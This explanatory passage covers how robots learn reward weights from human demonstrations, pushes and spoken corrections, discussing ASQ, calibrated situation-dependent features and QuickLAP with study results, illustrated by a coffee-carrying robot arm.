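In the last step, the robot assumes that the person attended to the laptop only in the new demonstrations and to the other features only in the old ones. In the gradient, the difference between each feature's demonstrated and expected totals is multiplied by that feature's β_i. If the laptop's β_i is close to zero in the old demonstrations, the new ones mostly determine its weight.

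High variance is only a rough sign of neglect. If the laptop always stands at the far edge of the table, every path keeps about the same distance from it, so the variance is low and she seems to have been careful even if she wasn't. The test also treats the features as independent. When laptop distance and uprightness always improve together, both may vary little, and the robot won't ask about either, even though the demonstrations can't separate their weights.

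ASQ first has a language model remove irrelevant features so that the robot doesn't ask about things that don't matter. The prompt has the model judge what a typical human would consider necessary for the task and exclude doubtful cases. In the experiments, a bowl was one of the objects the filter was meant to remove. The owner with her grandmother's bowl is not typical, so the filter would probably remove the feature the robot needs to ask her about.

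### Do targeted demonstrations help?

The simulated tests used the coffee scene with features for the laptop, the table, the person and the tilt of the cup. A simulated person gave 10 demonstrations while ignoring one or two of these features, then up to 5 more while attending only to the features the robot asked about. The researchers then averaged the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest.

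When the person had ignored one feature, ASQ did better than asking about random features, regardless of which feature the person had ignored. When that feature was table height, the reward was high from the start, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. When the person had ignored two features, ASQ's advantage depended on which two. ASQ kept its advantage after the researchers added four irrelevant objects and the language model's filter. The simulated people ignored features completely, as did those in the robot's reference data, so real people's partial attention may be harder to detect.

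In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under three conditions. The robot named the feature, showed the path it would currently take, or gave no guidance. The table gives the average change in normalized reward.

| Condition | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| Robot shows its current path | −0.016 |
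| No guidance | −0.018 |

The differences between the first row and the other two are statistically significant, but the robot assumed focused attention only when it had named the feature. Without this assumption, the change in that condition was −0.017, no better than in the others. When the researchers made the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The gain therefore came mostly from how the robot fitted the weights, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations were better. Still, naming the feature justifies the assumption, because people nearly always reported focusing on the feature the robot had named, but often picked the wrong one after watching its path.

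Some people also misunderstood the request. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated how close it could safely go, while others stayed as far away as possible. The standard deviation of that feature was 0.137 with guidance and 0.062 without it. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

The study did not test the detection step, because the robot always named the right feature. It also did not test whether the robot can recognize when a person really doesn't care about a feature, since the researchers told every participant that all four features mattered. The paper suggests that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters. For the coffee robot, this would be quicker than asking for demonstrations, and it would suit an owner who knows whether she cares about the laptop.

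### Weights that depend on the situation

The laptop distance may also vary because the owner's behaviour depends on the mug. When the mug is full, she pushes the arm away from the laptop, and closeness falls from 0.9 to 0.4. When it is empty, she pushes the arm back onto the short path, and closeness returns to 0.9. With a step size of 2, the first push lowers the weight for closeness from 0 to −1.0 and the second raises it back to 0. The robot would keep switching between these two weights, even though she has been consistent.

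Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' calibrated features solve this by changing the feature's value instead of its weight. Suppose the robot has learned from the owner's answers to multiply closeness by how full the mug is. With a full mug, the value still falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the weight becomes −1.0. With an empty mug, the value is 0 on both paths, so the second push doesn't change the weight.

An earlier approach from 2023 switched features on or off depending on the situation. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead let a feature's value change gradually, which suits in-between cases such as a half-full mug.

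In their simulations, their method worked best when it froze the adjusted features and fit a weighted sum over them. Joint learning was less accurate, even though it had a small neural network for the reward and could keep changing the encoder. This suggests that a few weights are enough once the features account for the situation, at least when the true reward is a weighted sum.

In the user study, people disagreed about the stove much as they did about the distance to a person. Seven of the 12 participants broadly agreed on how a robot should treat a stove at different temperatures, while each of the other 5 had a different idea.

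### Adding words to a push

A remark during a push can prevent some of these ambiguities. QuickLAP, the method by Abi Nader and colleagues that combines a push with speech, adds one term to the expression behind the push update. For each weight, with δ as the change from its old value, the robot maximizes

δ ΔΦ − Λδ² / 2 − (μ − δ)² / 2σ²

The first two terms are those of the ordinary push, with Λ = 1/α. The last term pulls δ towards μ, the change that the language model suggests after reading the owner's words, and it pulls harder when the model's uncertainty σ² is low. Setting the slope to zero gives the update shown earlier:

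δ = (σ² ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

If σ² is very large, this becomes ΔΦ / Λ, the ordinary push update. If σ² is close to zero, the robot adopts μ.

The language model also receives the change in features caused by the push, which helps it interpret vague remarks. If a car has a traffic cone and a puddle beside it, "Stay away!" could refer to either, so the model should mark both as relevant and suggest small changes. If the person says "Stay away from cones", the model can justifiably suggest a large change for the cone alone.

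In the driving simulations, QuickLAP had a lower error after one correction than the methods without suggested weight changes had after four. But the push contributed little to the update. In the most complex driving scene, the error was 0.206 when the robot used both the push and the language model's suggestion, and 0.202 when it used only the suggestion. On the simulated arm, the corresponding errors were 0.044 and 0.043. The simulated remarks named the relevant feature fairly directly, so the language model could work out the right change without the push.

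The 15 real drivers in the user study spoke less directly, often saying things like "move to the right lane", which does not correspond to any one feature. This may explain why steering and speech together worked better than speech alone. Participants also ranked the combination above either input alone and found it easier to understand than steering alone, though not significantly easier to use. An earlier pilot, in which 12 experts worked with a robot arm, had shown no such advantage over language alone. This fits the explanation that physical input matters most when the words are imprecise.

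Speech also takes time to process. Recording took about one second, transcription one to two, and each of the two language model calls 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, so each correction took roughly three to six seconds in total. The researchers expect smaller models and faster transcription to bring this below one second. Until then, a moving arm may carry the coffee past the laptop before the system has processed the owner's words. An ordinary push update needs no language model and can change the path much sooner.
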